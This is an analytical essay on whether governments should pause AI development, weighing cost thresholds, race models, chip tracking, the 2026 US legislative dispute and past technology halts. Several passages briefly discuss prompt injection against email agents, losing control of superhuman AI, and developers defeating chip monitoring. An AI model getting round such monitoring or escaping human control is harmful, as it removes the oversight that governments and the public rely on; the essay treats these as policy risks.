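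The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, so a model that typically gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. Until they can, the developer would supply both the evidence of safety and the measurement that determines when that evidence is required.

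## Weighing a pause against carrying on

How sure a regulator should be that a system is dangerous before pausing it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Pausing a safe system wastes money, but letting a dangerous one run may do far more harm. The regulator can use estimates of both harms to calculate the probability of danger above which a pause is justified.

Let *p* be the probability that the harm occurs if everyone carries on, *L* the loss from that harm, *K* the loss from the pause itself, and *r* the share of *L* that the pause averts. Carrying on has an expected loss of *pL*. Pausing has an expected loss of *K* plus the part of *pL* that remains, *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Pausing therefore has the lower expected loss when *p* > *K*/(*rL*).

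If a pause costs $15 billion and would avert half of a $500 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 15/250, or 6 per cent. If rivals carry on and the pause averts only a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to 15/50, or 30 per cent.

A pause is harder to justify if a cheaper measure would avert much of the same loss. Suppose that removing some of the systems' permissions costs $1.5 billion and averts 40 per cent of the loss. This is worth doing if the probability of harm is above 0.75 per cent. The pause would cost $13.5 billion more and avert another 10 per cent of the loss, or $50 billion, so it beats the cheaper measure only if the probability of harm is above 27 per cent.

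These numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree about a danger can disagree about a pause. If the probability is 20 per cent and there is no cheaper measure, a regulator should pause if it expects rivals to join, but not if it expects them to carry on. If the cheaper measure is available, the regulator should choose that either way. Because the rule uses averages, it understates the case for a pause when a country could not recover from the loss.

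### Pausing something that nobody can fix

If nobody will ever repair a weakness, the danger returns when the pause ends, so the pause only postpones the loss. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, postponing a $500 billion loss by a year is worth about $14.6 billion. A one-year pause that cost $15 billion would therefore cost more than it saved, even if the loss were certain. This calculation is a poor guide when lives are at stake, because postponing a catastrophe by a year gives its victims another year of life. But anyone who believes that a danger is permanent has a better reason to ask for a ban, or for a different design without the flaw, than for a pause.

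If a repair is possible, the pause has to make it more likely to arrive before the harm does. Only the increase in likelihood counts, because researchers might have found the repair anyway. Suppose a pause raises the chance of a timely repair by 20 percentage points, and the repair would avert 90 per cent of the loss. The pause then averts 18 per cent of the loss on average, just above the example's threshold of about 17 per cent.

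Prompt injection may justify a pause even if the models' vulnerability to it is never fixed, because developers can also use the time to limit the harm an attack can do. They already know how to stop an email agent from sending messages or making payments on its own, so a pause on unrestricted agents could end as soon as those limits were in place. By contrast, no one can estimate how long it would take to bring a superhuman AI under control.

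A pause can also give a government time to set up a regulator, or researchers time to find out how bad the weakness is. These are weaker reasons to pause than the prospect of a repair, since a new regulator may have no effective safeguards to require and the research may show that the danger is permanent. They still have some value, because a government that learns this can replace the pause with a ban.

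A halt on training achieves much less once developers have trained a dangerous system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments would then need to restrict inference (running the model).

### Waiting for better information

Even when carrying on looks worthwhile on average, waiting can be better if it lets a government decide later with more knowledge. Economists call this benefit option value. Suppose a new system has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. It would bring $100 billion in benefits if it is safe and a $1,000 billion loss if it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth $45 billion on average (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000).

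Suppose that a year of tests would settle whether the system is safe, and that the delay would reduce the benefits by $15 billion. The government would release the system only if it passed, so waiting is worth 0.95 × $85 billion, or about $81 billion. If nobody learned anything from the tests, releasing the system a year late would be worth only about $31 billion, and it would be better to release it immediately.

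The choice also depends on whether the harm is reversible. If the government could withdraw a dangerous system after it had done $20 billion of damage, an immediate release would be worth $94 billion, more than waiting would be. Many failures of email agents are reversible in this way, though nobody can recall private correspondence once a stranger has it. Losing control of a superhuman AI might be irreversible, which makes information more valuable, but the tests needed to get it would also be much harder to design.

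Carrying on can also close off choices. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers could find ways to defeat the monitoring of AI chips, or that governments might suspect this strongly enough to stop trusting the monitoring. States might then have to show each other everything their chips were doing, or switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would also end the income from existing AI, so a later pause would cost much more than an earlier one. This is a good reason to start tracking chips now, which a government can do without deciding whether to pause.

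### What economic models recommend

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of gradual adoption as an alternative to a halt or full speed. In the model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be harmful, and society learns about the risk over time. The best policy in this model is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

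If a technology's possible damage is large and grows with its productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, contrary to the usual argument for speed. Unregulated companies adopt it too fast when they don't pay for all the damage they cause. A single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best outcome may come from combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular industries.

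This model describes adoption, so it applies more naturally to using agents than to training frontier models. It supports letting agents summarise email while keeping them away from bank payments until people know more. Its advice depends on learning from experience, which works for harms that first appear on a small scale but would be much less useful for a catastrophe that gave no warning.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much it is worth spending to avoid such a catastrophe. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending about 5 per cent of output a year to avoid it could be justified. He compares this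 with the Covid pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In most of the scenarios he models, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year is justified, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

Jones calculates a budget for making AI safer, and his figures depend on how much the spending reduces the risk. The value of a pause also depends on how much it reduces the risk, so a pause that had no effect would be worth nothing, however great the original risk. One that reduced the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would be worth $10,000 a person.

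Whether a pause would help also depends on the route to catastrophe. According to Gilson (2026), Jones worries that someone might use AI to create a virus capable of killing everyone, and that a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity by itself, perhaps without malice. A pause on training could delay the superintelligence, but it wouldn't stop someone from designing a virus with a model already on the market.

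### Could development simply move elsewhere?

The objection that other countries would carry on is much weaker for agents than for frontier models. A hospital that stops its email agent from sending patients' records protects those records whatever hospitals abroad do. But if an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens everyone, a country gains little by refusing to build one that its neighbour then builds. If the neighbour is also less careful, the pause could increase the danger, in which case it would not be justified however likely the harm was.

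Frontier training is hard to move or hide because it needs so many specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all advanced processors, and three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible at present, so governments could track new chips or, in the worst case, stop their production.

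A group of 26 researchers used this bottleneck to design a "hardwired" pause, which co-author David Krueger, a computer scientist, describes in *Fortune*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training. Stolen or smuggled inference-only chips would therefore be of little use for training a better model. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, reports the group's estimate that governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of the existing chips.

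In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, co-author William Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Anyone cheating on a pause would have to hide an operation of that size while pretending to use the chips for something else. He adds that OpenAI has more hardware than all of China. But he concedes that the tools for verifying what existing chips are doing are still in development.

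Research into better training methods is harder to stop than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that monitoring known chips can't rule out such research, or training that uses its results, in secret data centres. Three of the plan's co-authors write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the number of chips needed for a given result halved every year, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years, few enough that inspectors might miss them.

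The plan also needs the rival's consent. Co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that the group studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. An unwilling superpower would find it harder to expand its AI industry without foreign suppliers, but the plan doesn't show that such a country would have to stop.

### Would a state ever choose to pause?

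Many critics think no state would agree to a pause, because each does better by racing, whatever the others do. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to test whether racing is always in a state's interest.

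In the model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means that the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*, where *C* can be greater than 1 because extinction could be much worse than winning is good.

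The other two quantities are the leader's advantage in capability, *Δ*, and the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, *σ*. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = 0.15/*σ*. If *q* is the probability that the rival wins when both make the same choice, the model gives two thresholds:

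- a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if *C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*q* − 1;
- a state pauses even though its rival is racing if *C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*q* − 1.

In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states with *σ* = 0.1, both race if they think losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause, whatever they expect of each other. Between these values, each prefers to pause if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race. Their choice then depends on whether they trust each other, and inspections could give them a reason to.

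In an uneven race, one state may pause while the other races. If the leader's advantage is 0.2 and *C* is 2, the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway, and the state behind races because racing is its only real chance of winning. In an even race, both thresholds fall when winning matters less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 at *W* = 0.7. Greater uncertainty also favours a pause, because racing then improves a state's odds by less.

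Roussel and colleagues therefore have a good answer to the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. Their model is much weaker as evidence that real states would pause. They take the 15 per cent risk from surveys of researchers, whose estimates vary widely. They leave out cheating, elections and the chance to respond to a rival's move. They also expect that adding more states would make a pause less likely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

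For an argument about unfixable systems, the model's most important assumption is that pausing always makes superintelligence safe. In the model, a state that pauses can still win the race and build a safe superintelligence. If nobody can make superintelligence safe, that outcome is impossible, and the states are choosing between a catastrophe and never building superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and the testing institutes that several governments then set up. This is good evidence of concern, but a government sacrifices far less by testing AI than by giving it up. Nautilus reports that by late 2026 both the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation.

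### What a pause gives up

Existing models would keep working during a hardwired pause, so businesses and patients would keep what they have but lose future improvements. That loss could still be large. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, went into AI because he came to see it as the best way to speed up medical research.

Medical benefits deserve more weight than ordinary economic growth. Jones's earlier paper *The A.I. Dilemma* examines when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop (abstract quoted in himaginary 2023, *AIジレンマ*). In Jones's model, people value extra income less as they get richer, so growth alone may not justify much risk of extinction. But if AI also greatly reduced death rates, people might reasonably accept a larger risk, because the gain and the possible loss would both be measured in lives.

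Suppose a one-year pause delays a medicine that would save 100,000 lives a year. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by just one in 80,000. But a pause that let a careless developer take the lead could easily increase the chance of extinction by more than that. Whether a pause raises or lowers this risk therefore matters more than how many lives are lost to the delay.

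### Jumps and permanent halts

Critics also worry that progress held back by a pause would arrive all at once when the pause ended. Suppose better chips and methods let each year's model use four times as much effective computing power as the last. If developers skip a year, the next model could use 16 times as much as its predecessor. Developers would have no intermediate model in which to discover problems, so the pause could make the next step more dangerous.

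The hardwired pause partly answers this objection. If factories stop making training-capable chips and governments phase out the old ones, nobody will have a large stock of them when the pause ends. Researchers could still find better methods during the pause, so a government could lift it in stages, allowing a fourfold increase first and the next one only after tests. That would work only if the government kept enough control over the chips to enforce each stage.

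The opposite worry is that a temporary halt never ends. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate, opposes a worldwide pause even if governments could achieve one, because the global institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. This is a serious objection to a system that monitors every computer, which governments might eventually need if training became efficient enough to run on a few chips. It carries little weight against inspecting a handful of chip factories, and almost none against a rule that email agents must get permission before making payments.

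A halt can also become permanent because nobody acts to end it. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause under which the moratorium continues until new legislation "expressly terminates" it. A deadlocked Congress would keep the halt in place whether or not anyone still thought it necessary. With an expiry date, the halt would instead lapse during a deadlock, even if the danger remained.

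Preventing a jump makes a pause harder to end. If researchers found a reliable method of control in the second year of a hardwired pause, the world would still have to rebuild its capacity to make training chips. People who fear a catastrophe may gladly accept that delay, but those who expect great benefits from AI would see it as a loss that the pause's supporters should include in *K*.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

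The demand for a frontier pause dates to March 2023, when an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, as quoted by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), sought a public and verifiable pause, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Roussel and colleagues count more than 30,000 signatories. Acemoglu was one of them, according to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, which reported no discernible pause as a result.

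The demand for a pause returned in 2026 with much more political support. Krueger, who founded a non-profit that warns of AI's risks, calls for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium". He notes that 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres in November's midterm elections went against the industry, and cites polls in which Americans favour a pause on AI itself. Voters can object to a data centre because of their electricity bills, so the polls are better evidence of what they think about AI. The polls and ballot results make a pause more feasible, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

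Krueger writes that the hardwired plan would work without trusting China. Inspectors would indeed replace trust, but the plan still needs China's agreement and verification tools that aren't ready. The plan therefore supports negotiating a pause more strongly than starting one immediately. An "indefinite" halt also differs from the pause of about ten years that Holliday describes. An indefinite pause is hard to distinguish from a ban unless someone states what would end it.

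The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September and introduced on 23 September, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. Treating the two differently is coherent if the sponsors believe that nobody will ever control superintelligence and that rules can make lesser systems safe.

The ban's reach depends on how it defines the AI it covers, and that definition changed within three weeks. The summary Sanders and Casar published with the announcement includes AI that merely matches human abilities, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

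The difference could decide whether the ban covers products already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term roughly means AI that matches people at most tasks, so the earlier wording might have prohibited Astra. The later wording gives OpenAI more room to argue that Astra is legal.

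The sponsors' best argument relies on the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The office claims that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI had held back its largest training run the month before, though it had decided for itself when to restart.

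Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". According to the article, the bill has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Krueger argued that the new Congress would be more receptive, and quoted a Democratic representative who wants a pause to be at the top of her party's agenda.

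Amodei gave his main reply at the end of November, in the essay that calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and he also thinks that the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the threshold rule, this means that careful developers can reduce *p* while carrying on, so a pause has less danger left to avert. Roussel and colleagues do not model racing with more attention to safety, but they suspect it would be rational only in very specific circumstances.

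Amodei favours legislation that would slow development without stopping it. Critics quoted by Common Dreams (2026) think his plan would fail. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models one at a time can't work, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, and that companies would carry on as before with official approval. If they are right, halting the whole category makes more sense than approving individual models. But the halt would also be hard to end, because nobody could reliably tell whether the next model was safe.

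In his newsletter, thezvi asks Amodei more precisely whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. Such a pause would largely remove Amodei's objection about authoritarian states, leaving his other two reasons. Amodei had given a partial answer in February. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had gone further, saying he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing.

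Amodei says that if Anthropic concluded that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". So he accepts that an unfixable danger would be a reason to halt, but disputes that AI poses one. His argument about rivals also assumes that AI can be controlled, because an AI that nobody can control would be as dangerous to an authoritarian state as to a democracy. A state might still build it, either because it was less worried or because it hoped to succeed where Anthropic had given up. If Anthropic stopped alone, the direct effect on the danger might be small, but a leading developer abandoning its business would be strong evidence to everyone else that the danger couldn't be fixed.

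That evidence would come only if Anthropic recognised it had been wrong. thezvi says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks the company can build AI safely, or why he expects to find out in time if it can't. Anthropic could make the promise more credible by announcing in advance which test results would lead it to stop, and by letting someone without a stake in the company judge whether they had occurred.

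## What past pauses on technologies rested on

Anthropic says it would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. People who halted other technologies seldom waited until they had concluded that the technology could not be made safe. Some acted on a theoretical argument, some acted on accidents involving similar technologies, and in one case regulators acted only after two planes had crashed.

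### The US military's internet voting system

At the start of 2004, the US Defense Department was preparing to let soldiers and other Americans abroad vote over the internet. The consulting firm Accenture was building the system, called the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE), for $22 million. It would have collected up to 100,000 real votes that year from people registered in seven states, and a full version could have served about six million people. Voters would have needed only a Windows computer and a web browser.

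The department's voting assistance office asked a panel of experts to review the system's security. In January, four of them published their own report, *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004), without waiting for the others. They argued that an attacker anywhere in the world could block votes, spy on them or change them, perhaps without anyone noticing. Election officials had no control over the voter's own computer, where a malicious program could display one choice and send another. SERVE kept no paper record checked by the voter, so a recount would count any altered votes again.

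The four reviewers praised the skill of SERVE's engineers and did not blame them for the system's vulnerabilities. They wrote that these "cannot be fixed by design changes or bug fixes" because they came from the internet and home computers themselves. The reviewers had looked at many variations on SERVE and found the same weaknesses in each. They thought the department had taken on "an essentially impossible task", and advised it to shut the project down and try nothing similar until someone had fundamentally redesigned the internet and home computers, or made an unforeseen breakthrough. They suggested voting kiosks that did not rely on the internet or voters' own machines as a starting point for an alternative.

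This is a careful claim that the danger cannot be fixed. It locates the problem in the internet and home computers, covers the foreseeable future, and specifies which developments would change the reviewers' minds. It also addresses the possibility of a lesser measure.

SERVE was not yet in use and nobody had attacked it, so the evidence came from attacks on similar systems. Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues (2004), in a later peer-reviewed article, *Analyzing Internet voting security*, cite a worm that infected 360,000 computers in 14 hours and an online election in Canada that attackers disrupted in 2003. They considered it impossible to estimate the probability of a successful attack, and warned that an apparently successful trial would prove little, because a well-hidden attack leaves no trace and a bigger system would later be a more tempting target. That is a good reason not to treat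 a trial with no detected attacks as proof of safety, but it also meant that no trial could provide much evidence that SERVE was safe.

Michael Shamos, a fellow panellist who supported internet voting, thought the critics had exaggerated. Government Executive's *Voted Down* (2004) reports that he dismissed the table they showed the panel, which listed attack methods with a probability for each, as "all just guessing". He pointed out that nobody closed all the banks when the first one was robbed. The comparison is weak because a bank customer can see that money is missing and the bank can refund it, whereas nobody can look up a secret ballot and correct it.

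Thad Hall, another panellist, acknowledged that the office had deliberately invited known opponents of electronic voting. The report is therefore poor evidence of what experts in general believed, but its technical argument doesn't depend on who made it.

On 30 January, ten days after the report reached the press, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled the use of SERVE in the November election. Garamone (2004) reports in *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans* that the department could not ensure the votes would be legitimate, and that Wolfowitz would reconsider only if researchers could prove the system would maintain the votes' integrity. This put the burden of proof on SERVE's supporters. Research continued, so the halt was narrower than the one the four reviewers wanted. It also applied only to SERVE, and Michigan's Democrats voted online in their own contest that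 year.

### Internet voting since 2004

Wolfowitz had set a very demanding condition for ending the pause. Nobody produced the proof he asked for, and the pause in effect became permanent. The voting assistance office (FVAP) kept studying electronic voting for a decade, including a version of the kiosk idea with a paper record. Its *Electronic Voting Demonstration Project Research* explains that Congress used the fiscal 2015 defence act to remove the requirement for an electronic voting project, and that the department no longer pursues one.

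In January 2026, 21 computer scientists, including Jefferson and Simons, again argued that no known or foreseeable technology can make internet voting secure (Princeton CITP, *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, 2026). Researchers had meanwhile tried a new fix that lets voters check whether the system recorded their votes correctly. The 21 scientists argue that malware can infect the checking app too, and that few voters will use it. They add that a voter who discovers that the system recorded their vote incorrectly can't prove it, and officials can't cancel an election because of a few unproven complaints.

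Election security specialists still largely accept the reviewers' claim after 22 years. But Estonia has offered online voting since 2005. Voters in its October 2025 local elections cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, about 46 per cent, according to Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025). RIA, the state agency responsible for the system, reports in *I-voting* (2025) that it detected no attacks on election systems during the 2024 European election week and that nearly 10 per cent of online voters checked their votes.

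If a random one in ten voters check their votes, malware that alters 50 votes has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping every check (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Large-scale cheating would therefore probably lead to complaints, though officials would still have to decide whether to believe them. One of the 21 scientists, replying to a reader's question, notes that Estonia relies on national identity cards, which the United States lacks, and that Estonian voters' computers remain open to attack. Estonia has accepted the remaining risk without disproving the claim that the weakness is unfixable. Computer users likewise accepted the remaining risk from the processor flaw Spectre, which led to no pause.

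### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result in bacteria. Their usual host was *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee acknowledged that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It had no legal power to enforce the request, but its members included leading researchers in a small field, and by most accounts their colleagues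 complied.

The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions for riskier experiments included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded in June 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as tests showed less danger than people had feared. By 1982, human insulin made by bacteria was on sale.

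Nobody knows of an outbreak caused by this research. The later tests suggest that the danger was small all along, though the precautions may also have worked. The scientists of 1974 could not have known that the danger was small. Most of the postponed work was delayed by less than a year.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Some virologists make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. The US government stopped funding this kind of "gain-of-function" research in 2014. Two teams had already made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, government laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and one laboratory sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. None of the accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous, but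 they showed that well-run laboratories make mistakes.

Experts disagreed enormously about the risk. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year's work on such a flu virus in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average, mostly because of a small chance of a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated that an infection would spread from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. The government could not determine how dangerous the work was from estimates so far apart, but it had a reason to find out before funding more.

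In October 2014 the White House announced that the government would not fund new projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. Scientists had to predict an experiment's result to know whether the pause covered it. The category also turned out to be too broad, as the pause initially stopped 21 projects and the NIH later exempted 10 of them.

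The pause on federal funding for gain-of-function research was to end once the government had a new policy for reviewing that research. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the policy was ready, although a policy does not by itself make a virus safer or establish how likely an accident is. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written another policy.

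### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, told airlines how pilots should respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In an analysis that a congressional committee later released, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it.

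The second Boeing 737 MAX crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA at first saw no "systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the planes. It grounded them on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two accidents were similar. The FAA's airworthiness rule let it act without waiting for another accident, but it did so only after the second crash.

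The category was easy to define because, among 737s, only the MAX models had the software, so older 737s kept flying. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, on condition that airlines install new software that compared two sensors, make other changes and retrain their pilots. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA grounded many MAX 9s for a few weeks. The 2020 conditions had addressed the fault that caused the crashes but did not guarantee that the planes had no others.

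### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, received a report of a breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. It imposed a temporary halt on ChatGPT on 31 March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Reuters reports that the Garante accused OpenAI of not checking users' ages and of having no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data.

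The order restricted what OpenAI could do with Italian users' data. As with the Fable 5 suspension, the company responded by withdrawing the service altogether. WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) notes that OpenAI believed it was obeying the law but had 20 days to explain how it would comply with the order or risk a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue.

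The Garante then gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet a set of requirements, and said its investigation would continue after the service returned (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, after offering users more information and more rights over their data (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023). It told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements the model made about people, and offered to delete the information instead. The Garante lifted the halt even though nobody could fix this flaw at the time.

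Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT let economists measure the disruption a halt causes. They used public GitHub records to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries. An early paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found that programmers affiliated with an organisation were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days. The economists later replaced that paper with a larger study whose results were quite different.

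Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 programmers for four working days before the ban and four during it. They found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two working days of the ban, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. They found weaker evidence that experienced programmers closed fewer bug reports.

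A longer study was less favourable to the ban. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) analysed 88,022 programmers over 16 weeks, including all four weeks of the ban, and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent. They also found that beginners gained the most from access, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The longer study is better evidence about a halt of several weeks, because software projects take longer than four days and the first days of a ban may be unusual.

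A 6.4 per cent loss over 20 working days is about 1.3 days' work for each programmer. Both studies count activity, which is only a rough guide to the value of the work. They also provide little evidence of how much would be lost by pausing a whole category of AI, since Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, and some reached ChatGPT through software that hid their location.

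### Proof, repair and exit

| Case | Evidence offered | Category | Who ordered the halt | Exit condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERVE, 2004 | Expert argument and attacks on similar computers | One voting project | Deputy Defense Secretary | Proof that the system would protect the votes | Nobody met the condition, and Congress dropped the project's mandate |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Possible hazards, with little data | Two kinds of experiment | Nobody: scientists agreed to stop | Better knowledge of the hazards, or containment | Work resumed with precautions, later relaxed |
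| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | Accidents with other pathogens, and disputed estimates | New work likely to make three kinds of virus more dangerous | The White House, for federal funding | A new review policy | Funding resumed, and a new suspension followed in 2025 |
| 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Aircraft models with the same software | Aviation regulators | New software, other changes and pilot training | Planes returned to service after 20 months |
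| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A data breach and suspected violations of privacy law | One company's service | Data protection authority | A list of measures with a deadline | Service returned after four weeks |

Only the 737 MAX had done grave harm before the halt. Italy's Garante acted on a reported breach and suspected violations of the law before finishing its investigation. The other three halts were precautions against something that had not happened. Decision-makers have therefore often paused a technology without proof of the danger, which weakens the objection that a pause on AI would be unusual because it relied on a forecast. These precedents don't show whether that forecast is accurate. The fears about recombinant DNA were mostly wrong, but the FAA estimated that there would be further 737 MAX crashes, and one followed within months.

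None of the five halts rested on proof that the danger couldn't be fixed. SERVE came closest, but its reviewers relied on expert judgement about the foreseeable future and acknowledged that a breakthrough was possible. The 737 MAX had a fault that engineers expected to repair. In the two biological cases, scientists couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, and they resumed work once they had rules for containing or reviewing the risk. These precedents suggest that better containment could be enough to end a pause on AI agents too.

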